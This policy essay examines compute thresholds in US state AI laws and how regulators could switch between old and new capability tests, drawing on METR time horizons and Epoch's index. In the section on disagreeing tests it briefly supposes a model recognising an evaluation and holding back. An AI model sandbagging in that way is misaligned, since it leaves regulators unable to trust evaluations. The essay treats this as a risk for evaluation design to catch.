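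Developers can also exploit the gap. *Beyond Training* lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more compute for inference. Some of these methods work only if the law doesn't count earlier training. The state laws try to count it, but none of the laws addresses inference compute.

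A regulator also has to find out that a large training run took place. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over many smaller sites, could undermine the first condition. A reporting duty would still legally cover such a run, but the regulator would depend more on the developer's honesty.

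The objection applies less to the leading companies. They have mostly used efficiency gains to build stronger models rather than to train the same model with less compute, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes capabilities rising through ever larger training runs. Their newest models will probably stay above the threshold, but it will increasingly miss companies that match today's best models a year or two later.

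Whether that matters depends on the law's purpose, and California's law is unclear on this point. The legislature said that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, but that addressing them might need a new law. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition at the frontier of AI development. If leading developers soon pass 10^26 operations easily, that instruction is a reason to raise the threshold. The efficiency objection is a reason to lower it, because a capability that was dangerous in a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer in one trained with 10^25. A single threshold can't identify both the largest models and a fixed level of danger for long.

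### How good are the replies?

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats thresholds as a way to select models for further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, which may then show what precautions are appropriate. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, similarly calls compute an initial filter and recommends complementing it with capability evaluations.

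Testing models that cross the threshold is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless models, since those models can pass the later tests. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the tests. A regulator can reduce that problem by setting the first threshold low, provided the duties attached to it are light. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 27 months of progress at the faster rate. Requiring a confidential form would be reasonable at 10^25, but requiring a yearly audit might not be.

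LawAI's second reply is to plan for revision. In its comments, LawAI warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete, and recommends periodic reviews by an official with the necessary information and expertise. The FRONTIER Act as introduced and the EU's AI Act both give an agency power to change the threshold. California provides for periodic reviews but does not give an agency that power.

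Others would add criteria, but the revenue test in the state laws doesn't extend coverage to efficient models, because it only narrows the group that the compute test has already selected. A small company with a very capable model could fall below both thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, as American law often does in finance and insurance, instead of trying to define which models to cover. That would keep a large developer covered however efficient its training became, but it would still miss small newcomers.

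Capability is closer to what legislators care about, and a law could use it to cover models below the compute threshold. But a company can't know its model's capabilities before training it, whereas it knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long. Capability evaluations are also too immature to be the only test of who has to follow the law. Capability therefore works better as a second test alongside compute than as a replacement for it.

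### Is the rule cheap to revise?

The reporting form is easy to revise. A few dozen companies at most would fill it in, and they already keep records of the chips they use. If companies reported the inputs to the calculation (parameters, tokens, chip-hours and the share spent on each stage of training) as well as the total, officials could apply a new counting rule to old reports. They could then still compare one year with another, which they might not be able to do after replacing an evaluation. In the two-period model, even a modest early benefit justifies acting now when a measure is this easy to replace.

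That benefit would include better thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", and see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Yet California does not require developers to disclose their training compute, even though it must review a definition based on that measure every year, so officials have to rely on voluntary disclosures and outside estimates.

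The threshold is becoming harder to change. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 originally let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Curl writes that the department can update the definition, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold.

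Thresholds are also harder to change when states copy each other's laws. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's quick alignment with California a "Sacramento Effect". Alignment helped companies, since work done to comply in one state largely carries over to the others, but New York gave up its distillation test to achieve it. If California alone now lowered its threshold, definitions would differ between states, and companies would probably lobby against the change. Each state therefore has some reason to wait for the others, much as television stations and set makers waited for each other.

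California's criteria for reviewing the definition also favour the existing measure. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two are sensible criteria, and compute meets them better than capability does. The department must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition so far as that fits the law's purposes. If Congress wrote 10^26 into a statute, it would be even harder for California to change its measure.

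Even so, the three legislatures could change the threshold quickly if they agreed, and New York dropped two of its tests within months of passing its law. The more likely danger is that nobody updates the threshold, because it still looks precise long after it has stopped selecting the right models. Legislators could let an agency adjust the threshold within set limits and make it expire unless the agency renews it. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect with the same threshold.

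## Could old and new AI methods run side by side?

The FCC kept the old NTSC television signal on the air for a time and allowed the new signal to be designed without NTSC's limits. A regulator could replace an AI test in much the same way. Developers would run both tests for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and then the old test would end. The new test could use different tasks and a different scale.

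The alternative is to accept a new test only if it gives results on the old scale, much like requiring a new television signal that old sets can read. Suppose a law measured AI agents as METR does, by the length of the tasks they can finish, in hours of human work. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the tests asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. That result is informative, but it has no obvious equivalent in hours. A regulator who required hours would have to invent a conversion or leave the task out.

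Television viewers stood to lose the use of sets they had paid for. Changing an AI test doesn't stop anyone's product from working, but regulators could become unable to tell whether this year's systems are more dangerous than last year's. Developers would have to replace software and procedures built around the old test. Laws and contracts may also refer to an old score, so someone has to decide what the same duty requires under the new test. Advance notice would be enough to protect the developers' investments. To compare systems across years and carry over legal duties, someone has to run both tests on the same models and see how the scores relate.

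### METR's change of tasks

METR ran old and new methods side by side when it revised its main measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of software tasks, or estimates the time for some tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

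In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 of the old tasks and left 102 as they were. At the same time it replaced its testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for the same models, including these:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
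|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fall inside the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes. If a law had required an outside review at three hours, GPT-5 would have moved from below the threshold to above it without any change to the model.

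The new tasks also showed a faster trend. The horizon of leading models had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR could separate the effects of the tasks and the software because it tested some models on the same tasks with both programs. On the old tasks, two of five models did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same horizons with either program (o3, for example, got 116 and 119 minutes). METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the change in horizons. Without this check, a regulator who changed the tasks and the software together could not tell which had changed the scores.

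The overlap was incomplete because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed major software changes. To get a trend back to 2019, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, as before, but the old and new trends share their three earliest points, which makes the agreement less impressive.

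The growth rate seems more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check also kept METR's tasks, and the January revision shows that changing the tasks can alter the recent rate by about a fifth.

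The scale also has a flaw that later tests should be free to avoid. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If new tests had to report in human hours, their results would be just as easy to misread.

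### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The benchmarks were not designed to be used together, but the index can link them because some models have been tested on several. The original paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

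The method comes from school examinations, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

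Because the computer fits all the values together, one model's value can shift slightly when other models take new tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ*. This is tolerable in research but would be awkward in law, since a company could cross a legal threshold because someone tested a competitor's model. A regulator who used such an index would have to freeze the scale on a stated date.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, and they found that several Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that includes images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries scoring models on four separate abilities instead.

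Two sets of scores can also have too few results connecting them to be compared directly. Anthropic built a version of the index for its own use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones for this reason.

Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into METR's time horizons. The fit is good overall (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect), but the estimates for individual models can be far off. Their formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5 and 37 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's original estimates of 138 and 56.

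The errors may be much larger when people extend a conversion to newer models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from the index with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap would remain even with a perfect conversion, because real work is messier than METR's tasks. But a law that relied on the converted number would rest on a large overestimate of what these systems do in practice.

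### What if the two tests disagree?

Suppose five models take both an old and a new test of hacking ability, and the law requires an outside review of any model that scores 50 or more on the old test.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 |
| B | 40 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 28 |
| D | 60 | 36 |
| E | 55 | 14 |

Both tests rank A, B, C and D in the same order, and for these four, every 10 points on the old test correspond to 8 on the new one. A score of 50 on the old test matches 28 on the new one. Model E doesn't fit this pattern. It ranks second on the old test but fourth on the new one, under which it would not be reviewed.

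E's developer may have trained it on questions like those in the old test, which would make the old score too high. The regulator can check by testing E on fresh questions in the same style. The new score may instead be too low, because the testers gave E the wrong tools or because E recognised the test and held back. Running the new test again with a different set-up might show this. Both scores may also be right, if the tests measure different skills and E has only one of them. More testing won't help in that case, and the regulator has to decide which skill matters for safety.

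The regulator also has to decide whether to use E in linking the tests. If it leaves E out, a score of 50 on the old test corresponds to 28 on the new one. Fitting the best straight line through all five models lowers that to about 24. A later model that scored 26 on the new test would need a review under the lower limit but not the higher one. With so few models, one odd result can move a legal limit, so the regulator should leave a model out only after finding a fault in one of its scores.

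### Starting before the old test is too easy

Running the old and new tests side by side helps little once every model scores near the top of the old one. One benchmark in Epoch's index, ARC-AGI, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from about 25% to 72%, but from 170 to 180 it rises only from 99.4% to 99.9%. Two models that both score 99% on the old test might score 20% and 70% on the new one, and the regulator couldn't tell which new score matches the old 99%. Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%.

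METR had this problem within weeks of its revision. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, as Understanding AI explains, but Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

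Small decisions about method also matter more for models near the top. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the result by only 5 to 10%.

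A new test can also be too hard to link to an old one. If the best models score only a few percent on it at first, as test designers often intend, all the scores bunch near the bottom. Ho and colleagues think this bunching makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. An overlap is most useful while a fair number of models score in the middle of both tests, and that period may be short because tests age so quickly. A regulator can lengthen it by adding tasks of intermediate difficulty or, like METR, by keeping many of the old tasks in the new test.

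### Counting compute twice

An overlap is simpler for compute, because developers don't have to rerun anything. Suppose a state now counts only the computation used to train the model itself, and decides to include the computation used to produce synthetic data. A developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 4 × 10^25 to produce the data. The old total is below the threshold of 10^26, but the new total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. For a year, the developer would report both totals from the same records.

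The two totals don't conflict the way two evaluations can, because the difference between them is known. During the year, officials would learn how many more companies the new count would cover, and could adjust the threshold before it took effect. They would also learn where developers can't supply the new figure, for example because another company produced the data and won't disclose how much compute it used. After that year, the old total would have no legal use and developers could stop reporting it.

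### Costs and safeguards

Testing AI models with both old and new methods would be a burden. METR says one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two. It involves about 1,000 runs, and several people have to check the suspicious ones for cheating. METR already skips some new models because it lacks capacity.

The rule should therefore specify who pays for the tests. Developers could reasonably pay for both tests on models they are about to release. The government should pay for new tests on retired models, because developers have little reason to and the tests mainly help the public compare one year with another. Developers should also have to keep a few retired models available to testers until the overlap ends, or the regulator will lose its links as METR did.

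Another danger is that developers will pick whichever result favors them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. It would get through 36% of the time if it had to pass only one test, but 4% of the time if it had to pass both. Requiring both would also reject more harmless models. A harmless model with a 10% chance of failing each test would fail at least one 19% of the time. The results of real tests would be correlated, which would make these differences smaller, but the choice of rule would still matter.

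The regulator should settle this before anyone sees the scores. Developers would have to report both results, and a worrying score on either test would lead to an outside review rather than a ban, which would be too harsh when one of the tests may be faulty. The review should have its own time limit, so that an unexplained disagreement like model E's doesn't delay a release indefinitely. The new test should have this legal effect for at least part of the overlap, since developers have little reason to game a test that doesn't count.

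The overlap also needs a firm end date from the start. The television simulcast's end date was only conditional, and it slipped from 2006 to 2009. METR stopped calculating first-version estimates for models released after November 2025 and left the old estimates on its website beside the new ones. That was easy because no legal duty depended on them. A regulator would need to publish the new equivalent of each old limit, and the law would have to adopt those figures on the end date. Otherwise developers might have to keep running the old test because some other rule still mentioned it.

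A fixed date for switching tests could force the regulator to adopt a new test that had proved worse than the old one. To avoid this, the regulator could set an earlier deadline, perhaps nine months into a one-year overlap, to publish the comparison of the two tests and confirm or reject the new one. If it rejected the new test, the old one would continue for one more fixed term while the regulator looked for a better replacement. If the regulator had not decided by the end of the overlap, the new test would take over.
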